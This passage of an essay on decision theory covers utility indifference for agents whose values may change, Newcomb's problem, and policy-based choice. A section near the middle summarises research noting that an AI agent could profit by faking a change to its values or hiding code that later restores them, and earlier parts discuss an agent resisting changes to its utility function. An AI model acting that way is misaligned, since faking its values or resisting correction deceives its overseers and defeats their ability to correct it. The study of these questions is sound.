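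Here the agent mistakes learning about its values for having them replaced. It does better if it treats the right answer as an unknown fact and judges each possible future by the values that are correct in it. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake", and its values will stay evenly split as long as it doesn't ask, asking is worth only 1 and the agent again prefers not to ask. Armstrong proposes that an agent that can predict its future values should adopt them now, but he admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

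He therefore also offers a more direct method, which adds a compensating term to the agent's score whenever its function changes. If the function changes from u to v, the new score is

U = v − E(v if the change happens) + E(u if the change doesn't happen)

where E is the agent's expectation at the time of the change. The stamp collector expects 100 stamps if it stays as it is and 1,000 clips if it changes.

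| Clip function | Expected clip score | Subtracted | Added for stamps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per clip | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| A hundredth of a point per clip | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| A hundredth of a point per clip, plus 95 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 100 |

The collector expects 100 either way, however we scale the clip function, so it gains nothing by seeking or resisting the change. After the change, the added and subtracted numbers are constants, so the agent collects clips. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* describes the correction as the difference between the two expected values, which in the first row is 100 − 1,000 = −900.

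*Proper value learning through indifference* explains why a more obvious correction fails. That correction would compensate the agent for what it loses by its present function, as with Gandhi's price. The collector would lose 80 stamps, so it would receive 80 points. But then it would expect 1,080 points after the change, so it would seek the change. It would also resist having 10 subtracted from every value of its present function, because it would seem to lose 10 points even though its preferences would stay the same.

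The compensated agent judges a change to its utility function by its total score across the change, rather than by its present function. By its present function, becoming a clip collector means 80 fewer stamps, which is clearly bad. Judging by the total score is normally a mistake, but the constants prevent it from affecting what the agent does.

The compensated collector sometimes behaves very short-sightedly. Suppose it can take 5 stamps today or 8 next week, and its utility function will change tonight. Armstrong proves that it will wait for the 8, as if it were going to remain a stamp collector. By next week it no longer cares about stamps, so it gets none. An agent that judged by its present function and foresaw the change would take the 5. The compensated collector would also destroy a machine that could make 1,000 clips to gain one stamp, since any effect on the expected number of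 clips cancels out. Armstrong thinks indifference requires this willingness to sacrifice future values, though he admits that it may be undesirable. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call the aim "seamless transition", meaning that the agent acts as if it did not expect the change.

One reader of the essay worried that an indifferent agent would let a saboteur change its values too. The reply was that the compensation applies only to changes made by a specified process, such as a conversation with its programmers, and that the agent would resist any others. This helps only if the designers can specify the process well.

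The method also requires that utility be bounded, or at least that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of it. If both expectations were infinite, their difference would be undefined.

The compensated collector still prefers not to die. If Omega offers it the clip function with a one in ten chance of dying, and death leaves it with no stamps, accepting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and refusing is worth 100. Omega can't improve the offer by doubling the clip function, because the amount subtracted also doubles.

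## Newcomb's problem under ordinal and cardinal utility

In Newcomb's problem, the prize depends on a forecast of the player's choice, whereas the earlier offers only required Omega to know what the player valued. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay.

The player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast their choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected them to leave the open one.

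| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick kept both boxes closed and gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, open the smaller box to make the story easier to follow. This doesn't change the problem, because the player already knows what that box contains. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, Newcomb would have taken only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is.

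### Good news and good effects

The expected utility of an act weights the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability given the act, but evidential and causal decision theory interpret "given" differently. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news is that one performs it, so it uses the probability that the player would assign to an outcome on learning that they had chosen the act. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version uses the probability that the outcome would result if the player chose the act.

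Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, does both calculations for a player who is 99 per cent confident in the forecast and values every dollar equally. The evidential values are

Closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let c be the player's probability that the million is already in the box. The choice can't change what is there, so c is the same for both acts:

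Closed box only: c × 1,000,000

Both boxes: c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more, whatever c is and however good the predictor.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists some advantages of the evidential method. Conditional probability is better understood than causal influence, and an act's evidential expected utility equals its utility in Jeffrey's sense, which is its news value. Causal theorists have to accept that a rational person sometimes chooses the less desirable of two acts.

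Causal decision theorists reply that good news is the wrong thing to aim at. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking without cancer has a utility of 1, neither smoking nor having cancer has 0, smoking with cancer has −9, and cancer without smoking has −10. If cancer is 80 per cent likely given that one smokes and 20 per cent likely given that one doesn't, smoking has an evidential value of −7 and not smoking has −2. An evidential theorist who relies on these figures gives up smoking, although smoking would raise their utility by 1 whether or not they get cancer.

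An evidential player may also pay to stay ignorant. Suppose the forecast is 95 per cent reliable and the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the closed box unless it receives $100,000. A player who saw the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, and the expected payoff conditional on taking both is only $51,000. Paying and then taking only the closed box has an expected payoff of $950,000 − $100,000 = $850,000, so the evidential player pays.

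### What the ranking can settle

The best-known argument for taking both boxes is that doing so is better whether or not the million is there, so it dominates taking one. If the million is in the box, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The argument requires only that the player prefer the larger amount in each case, which an ordinal scale records. It doesn't matter how much better the larger amount is, or how likely the million is to be there.

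In another version of the argument, a friend who wants the player to do well can see inside the closed box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend hopes the player will take both boxes. So even without asking, the player knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend.

Both versions also need the premise that the choice does not affect the contents. Without such a premise, dominance gives absurd advice. A student might reason that they will either pass or fail an exam, and that in either case they will have more fun if they don't study. This ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Schmidtz and Wright show that the dominance also disappears if we divide the possibilities differently:

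| | Forecast correct | Forecast mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the second table, neither act is better in both columns. Schmidtz and Wright think this table misleads a player who knows that the choice has no influence on the forecast, because it hides the dominant option. If they could not rule out such an influence, they would take only the closed box.

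That response depends on how much the sums are worth. Suppose the player thinks there is a probability q that their choice fixes the contents, and that otherwise the contents are already settled. If every dollar is equally valuable, taking only the closed box is better when q is above 0.1 per cent. But if $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 have utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, q has to be above 50 per cent, even if the player is sure that any settled contents include the million. So a causal theorist needs cardinal utility unless they are certain of the causal premise.

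The evidential argument needs cardinal utility in most cases. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the chance that the forecast was correct given either choice. The chances of reaching each sum are then

| Chance of receiving at least | Closed box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | p | 1 |
| $1,000,000 | p | 1 − p |
| $1,001,000 | 0 | 1 − p |

As with the decks of cards, a ranking decides between two options only if one has at least as good a chance on every line and a better chance on at least one. Taking only the closed box meets this condition when the predictor is perfect (p is 1), because it gives a certain million and taking both gives a certain thousand. Taking both boxes meets it when p is one half or less. When p is between one half and 1, each option has the better chance on some line, so the evidential verdict depends on the sizes of the steps.

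With a perfect predictor, the causal and evidential arguments both rely only on how outcomes are ranked, so a more precise measure of utility could not resolve the conflict between them.

Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed in which the two arguments also conflict, but taking the dominant option looks foolish. The player is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. The bet is on whether these determine that they will keep their arm down.

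| | They determine that the arm stays down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is better in each column, and the player can't affect the past or the laws. But anyone who raises their arm is in the second column and loses $1, while anyone who keeps it down wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the player should keep it down. He proposes evaluating each act evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond the player's influence determine the choice, and causally on the assumption that they don't. The player then averages the two results, weighted by how likely each assumption is, which again requires cardinal utility.

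### How accurate the predictor must be

The two evidential values for an accuracy of p are

Closed box only: p × U($1,000,000) + (1 − p) × U($0)

Both boxes: p × U($1,000) + (1 − p) × U($1,001,000)

The first is greater when

p > [U($1,001,000) − U($0)] / {[U($1,001,000) − U($0)] + [U($1,000,000) − U($1,000)]}

If utility is proportional to money, the right-hand side is 1,001,000 / (1,001,000 + 999,000) = 0.5005, so a predictor who is right 50.05 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, is accurate enough. The threshold is a ratio of utility differences, so changing the zero or the unit of a cardinal scale doesn't affect it. A change that preserves only the ranking can move it almost anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent.

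The constructed utilities below all rank the four sums in the same order. The second row uses the logarithm of total wealth for a player who already has $50,000, with zero set at that starting wealth. The third uses ln(V + 1), where V is the amount won.

| How the player values the sums | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 50.05% |
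| Logarithm of total wealth | 0 | 0.0198 | 3.0445 | 3.0455 | 50.2% |
| ln(V + 1) | 0 | 6.909 | 13.8155 | 13.8165 | 66.7% |
| The first $1,000 matters most | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 95.2% |

The last player might need $1,000 tonight for a drug that will save their life. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to this player, and both boxes are worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91, so they take both. For a player who values every dollar equally, the closed box alone is worth 900,000 at the same accuracy and both boxes are worth 101,000, so that player takes only the closed box. Both players are evidential theorists who agree about every fact and about the order of the prizes.

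The result doesn't depend on the odd assumption that the final $1,000 adds as much utility for the last player as the $999,000 before it. If the final $1,000 added almost nothing, the threshold would still be about 91 per cent.

Kment, Wolpert and Benford, and the textbook chapter all assume for simplicity that utility is proportional to money. For most people this is harmless, because the ordinary diminishing value of money barely raises the threshold. The assumption matters more when the chances are small. In *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, John Q (2016) asks how likely one is ever to meet such a predictor. If the chance is one in ten, a disposition to take only the closed box has an expected gain of 0.1 × $999,000 = $99,900. But he notes that a risk-averse maximiser would value a one in a thousand chance of $1,000,000 at less than a guaranteed $1,000.

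The predictor's overall accuracy may also be the wrong figure to use for p. Suppose 95 of every 100 players take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts "both". It is right 95 per cent of the time, yet everyone who takes only the closed box gets nothing. Schmidtz and Wright mention a related warning from Isaac Levi. A 90 per cent chance that the player takes one box, given a one-box forecast, does not imply a 90 per cent chance of a one-box forecast, given that the player takes one box. The evidential calculation uses the second probability.

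### A ranking for the predictor

The predictor in the usual story is not a player in the sense of game theory. The encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem* points out that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes and that its move depends probabilistically on the player's choice. The political scientist Steven Brams instead treats the problem as a game between two players who each rank the outcomes.

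In a constructed version of Newcomb's problem, the player ranks the four possible sums from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The predictor cares only about being right, so it ranks a correct prediction 2 and an incorrect one 1.

| | Forecasts "closed box only" | Forecasts "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the closed box | Player 3, predictor 2 | Player 1, predictor 1 |
| Player takes both | Player 4, predictor 1 | Player 2, predictor 2 |

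If each moves without responding to the other, the player takes both boxes, because 4 is better than 3 if the closed box is full and 2 is better than 1 if it is empty. The predictor can work this out from the player's ranking, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the player gets $1,000, their second-worst outcome. But if the predictor responds to the player's choice, as it would if it could see that choice in advance, the player is choosing between 3 and 2, so they take only the closed box and get the million.

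Rankings alone can therefore produce either answer, depending on who responds to whom. The answer also depends on the predictor's preferences. If the predictor cared most about keeping its million, it would leave the closed box empty whatever the player did, and the player should take both boxes in either version. A ranking can show that the predictor prefers to be right, but not that it is right 90 per cent of the time. If the predictor can make such errors, the player needs cardinal utility again to weigh them.

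Brams also wrote an article on the link between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, which David Lewis cites in *Prisoners Dilemma*. In Lewis's version, each of two prisoners can take a box containing $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't take theirs. Each prisoner faces Newcomb's payoffs, with the other's choice in place of the forecast. If the prisoners think alike, a prisoner who leaves the $1,000 has good evidence that the other will do the same.

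The usual prisoner's dilemma, where the outcomes are prison terms, has its own threshold. Suppose each prisoner serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 8 years. If every year is equally bad, a prisoner who follows evidential decision theory stays silent when the chance that both choose alike is above two thirds. At 80 per cent, silence means an average of 2.4 years and confession means 4. A prisoner whose main concern was to avoid the 8-year term might still confess.

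### Two different games

Wolpert and Benford argue that the two camps disagree because they are playing different games. They call the person who takes only the closed box Fearful and the person who takes both Realist. The two have different views of which probabilities the player controls.

Fearful thinks that the predictor sets its accuracy, which is the probability of each forecast given each choice, and that the player then sets the probability of each choice. If the predictor is perfectly accurate, the player does best by taking only the closed box. Realist thinks that the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and that the player then sets the probability of each choice independently of the forecast. In that game, taking both boxes is always best.

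These powers can't all exist at once. Suppose the player takes both boxes with a probability of three quarters, independently of the forecast, as Realist says they can. Then no forecasting method can be right more than three quarters of the time, so the predictor doesn't control its own accuracy. Now suppose instead that the predictor is 90 per cent accurate for each choice, as Fearful would allow, and the player chooses by tossing a fair coin. When the predictor forecasts "closed box only", the player takes only that box 90 per cent of the time, so the choice isn't independent of the forecast, though Realist requires it to be.

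Wolpert and Benford conclude that the problem is underspecified and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. Accuracy is irrelevant to their proof in the sense that the two games conflict at almost any accuracy above one half, but it still affects what Fearful should do. For example, if the $1,000 would buy Fearful a life-saving drug, and the four possible sums, from smallest to largest, have utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, Fearful should take both boxes unless accuracy exceeds 95.2 per cent.

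A causal theorist could also deny that the problem is underspecified, since in the story the predictor has already moved and the choice can't affect the forecast. Wolpert and Benford note that an ordinary game with Fearful's structure would have the player move first, contrary to the story. An evidential theorist can accept the story's order of events and still think that the player should take the correlation into account, so describing the problem as a game clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

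### "Why aren't you rich?"

People who take only the closed box question whether taking both is rational, since those who take both win less on average. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box win an average of $900,000, while people who take both win an average of $101,000.

Gibbard and Harper replied that a good predictor who richly rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich. Lewis similarly argues in *Why Aincha Rich* that he and his fellow two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because it was not in the box when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because of their choice of seat. Most one-boxers choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and take the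 smaller sum, whereas most two-boxers choose between $1,000 and nothing.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky denies that Omega rewards irrationality, since it pays everyone it expects to take only the closed box, however they reach that decision. A being that did reward irrationality might pay people only if they chose an option because it came last alphabetically in English. A two-boxer could get the same reward from Omega by making the same choice as a one-boxer, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody should claim to be more rational than someone whose mere choice they envy.

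James Joyce had already given the two-boxers' answer in a story about Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were the refusing type, but she envies Irene's options, not her choice. The million was never there for Rachel, so refusing the $1,000 would only have made her poorer.

Yudkowsky is right that Omega does not penalise any way of thinking. But this doesn't fully answer Joyce, because the payout depends on Omega's forecast of Rachel's choice, and she can't change the forecast by the time she chooses. Even causal theorists agree that she should commit herself to taking one box if she can before Omega examines her, since that would cause Omega to put in the million. Yudkowsky concedes that his essay is not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory.

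He also asks what you would do if your daughter had a usually fatal disease and the boxes held serums instead of money. The open box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and the closed box might hold one with a 95 per cent chance. Many people would feel a stronger pull towards the closed box in this case, although the evidential threshold is higher than with money. If the serums work independently and nothing else could save her, both together have a 96 per cent chance of success, so the predictor has to be right more than about 56 per cent of the time for evidential reasoning to favour taking only the closed box. The dominance argument still applies, because taking both boxes gives her a better chance whatever the closed box contains.

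The retort about riches relies on money as a measure of success, which can mislead. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and players need the first $1,000 for a life-saving drug, those who take only the closed box win far more money on average than those who take both. But their average utility is lower, at 0.855 against 0.91, so the two-boxers could ask them why they aren't better off. With a perfect predictor, the retort doesn't depend on such a measure, because every one-boxer does better than every two-boxer.

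Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* defends a causal theory on which the mark of rationality is the wealth a person's choices create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. Taking both boxes always creates $1,000 that would otherwise go to waste. *Richness and rationality* (2018) defends the view, shared by Lewis and Terry Horgan, that the argument from riches can't settle whether causal decision theory is correct. That seems right, because the argument persuades only those who already think a choice should get credit for riches it did not cause.

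### How philosophers divide

The latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, found no majority for taking either one box or two. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 respondents to the question accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent towards taking one, and about 31 per cent gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one.

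Specialists are not unanimous, though. *The philosopher's paradox* defends taking one box and lists Michael Dummett, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn among others who have done so. The general public may also favour one box. In 1974 *Scientific American* asked readers for their answers, and 483 of the 652 who replied chose one box, although they were not a random sample.

The PhilPapers question was only "one box or two boxes?", with no mention of the predictor's accuracy or the value of the money to the player. A causal theorist who accepts the usual story can answer without knowing either, but an evidential theorist could reasonably have said that it depends.

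## Offers that depend on what the predictor foresees

In the plain card game, Omega's forecasts make no difference, so causal and evidential decision theory both value a draw from the simpler deck at 1.8. The two theories can disagree only if the prize depends on what the player is going to do, as in Newcomb's problem, where Omega's forecast determines what is in the box.

### Doubling an expectation

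The wording of the offer can create such a dependence. A player's expected utility depends on everything that may happen to them, including the cards they are about to draw. "I will double your expected utility" is therefore a different offer from "I will double your utility", although it sounds like a more careful version of it.

Suppose a player is going to take exactly one card from the simpler deck, and let E be their expected utility just before they take it. A star should lead to 2E and a skull leads to 0, so

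E = 0.9 × 2E + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8E

The only finite solution is E = 0. Omega therefore can't keep this promise to anyone who will accept it, unless their prospects are worth no more than death. Someone who will refuse has an expected utility of 1, which Omega could double, but they never receive the doubled utility because they refuse. A player who will draw until death, too quickly to enjoy any winnings, also has an expected utility of 0, which Omega can double by doing nothing.

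The reader who called the game a sucker's bet came close to this point later in the same discussion. When another commenter, DanArmak, told him that a player can decide to draw once and never again, the reader replied that his expectations already included the decisions he was likely to make, and that if he kept drawing he would soon be dead. He saw two ways to understand the promise. Omega might double what his life would be worth if the cards didn't kill him, in which case he thought it foolish to draw at all. Or Omega might double the value he would actually get, taking into account that the cards could kill him. Omega would then have to fit an enormous amount of value into the few minutes before he died. He would happily draw on those terms, because he could check the changes Omega would have to make to him and to the universe.

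The second version is a different gamble, though. If the player has already received the value of a star before the next draw, drawing a skull can't undo it.

The first version makes sense if Omega doubles the value of the life the player would lead by stopping now. Before the first card, that is the life they would have had without Omega, which is worth 1. Successive stars raise the value to 2, 4 and 8, as in the earlier calculations, but the player gets the improved life only by stopping. Suppose a player who draws a star will stop with probability s and will otherwise draw until death. The first card is then worth 0.9 × 2s to them, which is more than 1 only if s is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). A maximiser that doubts that it will stop can therefore refuse a card it would take if it were the only card on offer.

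*Flipping Out*, an essay on staking the world on a coin toss, describes a similar difficulty with doubling the expected value of the universe. Any change large enough to do that would also greatly change the odds of human extinction, so we can't hold that risk constant. For example, if humanity has a one in three chance of a long future, raising the chance to two in three doubles the expected value without making the future any better. Omega could likewise double a card player's expected value by raising their chance of stopping in time from one in three to two in three, perhaps by talking them out of playing.

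### A reward for refusing

The forecast can also affect the prize directly. In a constructed game, Omega predicts whether the player will draw a single card from the simpler deck. If it predicts that they will refuse, it doubles their life in advance, from 1 to 2, without telling them. If it predicts that they will draw, it leaves their life at 1. The player then chooses whether to draw, and drawing a star doubles whatever life they have.

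| | Omega foresaw a refusal | Omega foresaw a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the card | 2 | 1 |
| Draw the card | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

A causal theorist draws, because the choice can't change what Omega has already done, and drawing is worth 1.8 times as much in either column. For an evidential theorist, the choice is also evidence about the column. If Omega is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes, the evidential values are

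Refuse: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Draw: 1.8p + 3.6 × (1 − p) = 3.6 − 1.8p

Refusing is better if p is above 2.6/2.8, or about 92.9 per cent. Newcomb's problem requires only 50.05 per cent when every dollar is equally valuable. The threshold is much higher here because Omega's advance gift is no larger than the prize in the deck. If the gift multiplied the player's life by ten, an accuracy of about 67.5 per cent would be enough.

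In Newcomb's problem, the causal argument needed only a ranking of the sums. In the card version, it needs cardinal utility however accurate Omega is, because drawing is a gamble in both columns. The evidential argument also needs cardinal utility if Omega can make mistakes. But if Omega is perfect, a ranking is enough for the evidential argument to favour refusing, because refusing brings a doubled life for certain, while drawing brings either a doubled life or death.

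That last result depends on the gift being as good as the star. If the gift raised the value of the player's life only to 1.9, refusing would still beat drawing when Omega is never wrong, by 1.9 to 1.8, but the player would give up a chance of something slightly better. If the gift raised it only to 1.7, an evidential theorist should draw even if Omega is never wrong.

### Rewards for having different values

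Omega predicts an act in that game, but others may also respond to what an agent values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain how this can give a maximiser a reason to change its utility function, even though the change won't improve its own choices. They write about artificial general intelligence (machines with broad human-like abilities) because others might be able to inspect a machine's code and see what it values.

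They give three conditions that would usually hold when such an agent wants to change its utility function: it expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can observe its utility function at least partly. The first condition can be met when the agent would not do as well by keeping its old function and acting as the new one would recommend. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless your utility function really changes, so imitating the new behaviour would not satisfy him.

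Promises are a less violent case. In a constructed version of one of their examples, a stamp collector expects to have 100 stamps. If Alice is nice, the collector will get 10 more, and the collector promises her 3 of them in return. Alice foresees that once she has been nice, the collector will have more stamps by breaking the promise, so she isn't nice.

Now suppose the collector visibly adopts a function that subtracts 5 points for a broken promise. After Alice has been nice, the collector gains 7 points by keeping the promise and 10 − 5 = 5 by breaking it. It will keep the promise, so Alice is nice, and the collector ends up with 107 stamps. The change is therefore worth making by its present function, which counts only stamps. If the change also carried a risk of death that would leave it with no stamps, it should accept a risk of up to about 6.5 per cent, so it should refuse the 10 per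 cent risk in the simpler deck.

Whether a change passes this test depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner, but two such agents would get nothing from each other. If two ordinary agents would split the money evenly, and a fraction m of the population has already changed, then changing is worth 80(1 − m) and staying the same is worth 50(1 − m) + 20m. Changing is worth more only if m is below 60 per cent.

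A visible commitment to honesty can do harm too. Their example is an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the defender is known to be able to lie, the attacker always raids. If the defender can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will take silence to mean that the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 in a raid, it loses an average of 50 when it can't lie and 10 when it can.

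An agent whose first change passes the test can still end up, after later changes, with values opposed to its original ones. Suppose one machine values only paperclips and another values only thumbtacks. They agree to value both equally, because each expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted. A powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave 300 of each item, while giving in would produce 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their new function, which counts each item as half a point, gives war 300 points and giving in 500. So the first machine ends up hating paperclips, although each change looked good by the function it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a clause forbidding later changes that would be worse by its original function.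 But allies might trust it less if its old values could still override the new ones.

The agent would do best by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't. Others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even if the change is real, the agent might have hidden a program that would later restore its old values.

### A better rule instead of a new function

An agent may be able to get the same rewards without changing what it values. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which the predictor Omega finds you dying in the desert. Omega will rescue you only if it foresees that you will pay it one cent after you recover. Paying can't benefit you once you are safe, but only people who would pay survive.

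The essay offers two explanations for why survivors pay. They may care about Omega as well as themselves, or they may care only about themselves but follow a decision rule that requires payment. The essay argues for the second because it makes fewer assumptions. One reader thought ordinary decision theory could explain the behaviour just as well, since people dislike breaking promises and a driver can often tell from body language whether a promise is sincere.

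Both survivors pay, but only the first does so because paying is better by their own utility function at that moment. The second needs another reason, and counterfactual mugging shows what that reason would be in a case where nobody's life has been saved.

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega says that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You will never meet it again, and you had no chance to commit to paying before the toss, because you learned about the game only afterwards.

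Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs you $100. Causal and evidential theorists both keep the money, since paying neither causes anything good nor brings good news about a coin you already know landed tails. The LessWrong entry *Counterfactual mugging* reports general agreement that you should commit yourself to paying if you can do so in advance. The dispute is about what to do if you didn't.

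One of Nesov's readers compared the case to a lottery with two tickets left, each costing $100, and a prize of $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Several readers thought you should pay him. Others pointed out that you will still live next to Bob and may want similar favours from him, whereas you won't deal with Omega again.

People who would pay Omega usually favour choosing by policy, which is a rule fixed in advance for what to do in every situation that may arise. An agent that chooses this way picks the policy that was best according to its beliefs before it learned how things turned out, then follows it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that such agents outperform those that choose each act based on what they have observed. An agent that selects policies can always select one that imitates the other kind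 of agent, but the reverse isn't true. This argument concerns performance as judged before the observation, whereas Nesov's puzzle is hard because you have already seen the coin.

Nesov's calculation also requires cardinal utility. Someone who needs their last $100 for a life-saving drug may do better with a policy of refusing to pay. By contrast, the argument for keeping the money after the toss requires only a preference for having $100 over not having it.

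In the card game with a reward for refusing, a policy of refusing is worth 1 + p and a policy of drawing is worth 3.6 − 1.8p, the same values the evidential theorist assigns. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Meacham's cohesive decision theory and the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also agree with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem.

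The agreement ends if Omega tells the player what it has done. Suppose it doubles the player's life only if it predicts that they will refuse the card when told of the doubling, and it tells them that it has doubled their life. Drawing is now worth 3.6 and refusing is worth 2, so causal and evidential theorists both draw. But if Omega is right with probability p, a policy of refusing after good news and drawing after bad news is worth 2p + 1.8(1 − p), while always drawing is worth 3.6 − 1.8p. If Omega is right more than 90 per cent of the time, the first policy is better, so a player who chooses by policy refuses the card.

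Choosing a policy in advance can also help an agent keep a secret. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice gets a high or low card and may reveal it. If she would always show a low card, then hiding her card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she must also hide a low one, even when showing it would help her. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but warns that this way of choosing makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that may arise.

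### Knowing that the policy will cost you

Choosing by policy can require people to do something they know will leave them worse off. A second constructed card game makes that loss as large as possible. Omega has already drawn a card from the simpler deck. If the card had been a star, Omega would have doubled the player's life, provided it predicted that the player would agree to die after a skull. The card was a skull, and Omega now asks the player to die.

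With a perfect Omega, a policy of agreeing is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and a policy of refusing is worth 1, so a player who chooses by policy agrees. A maximiser accepts the same odds and prizes in the plain game, but there a player who draws a skull dies without being asked. Here a player who draws a skull can refuse and keep a life worth 1, and loses nothing by refusing because they were never going to get the doubled life.

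MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), objects to the theory with a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion. Functional decision theory evaluates each choice by what would follow if your way of deciding led to it both now and in the predictor's simulation of you. If it had led to the left box, she would almost certainly have put no bomb there, and you would have saved $100. The theory therefore recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

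MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The principle forbids taking the bomb or agreeing to die after the skull. It would also forbid paying Omega the $100.

The *Counterfactual mugging* entry describes a variant that makes the principle look more costly. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who refuses in both gets nothing, so we can recommend the policy of paying from a ranking alone. Yet once the coin has landed, paying seems only to lose $100, because the $10,000 depends on what you would have done in the other case.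 The variant is a good reason to take policies seriously, but it doesn't show that you should pay in Nesov's original game, where people who pay on tails end up poorer.

How well a policy does also depends on which predictors exist. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. With the amounts in Nesov's example, a policy of paying is best only if No-mega's probability is below about 33 per cent. Another reader put the limit at 9/29, or about 31 per cent, because he treated the loss as a tenth of the prize. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a similar demon, which puts a million dollars in a closed box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those people leave with $1,001,000, while people who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000. Schwarz concludes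 that we can't say which disposition is more profitable without knowing more about the world.

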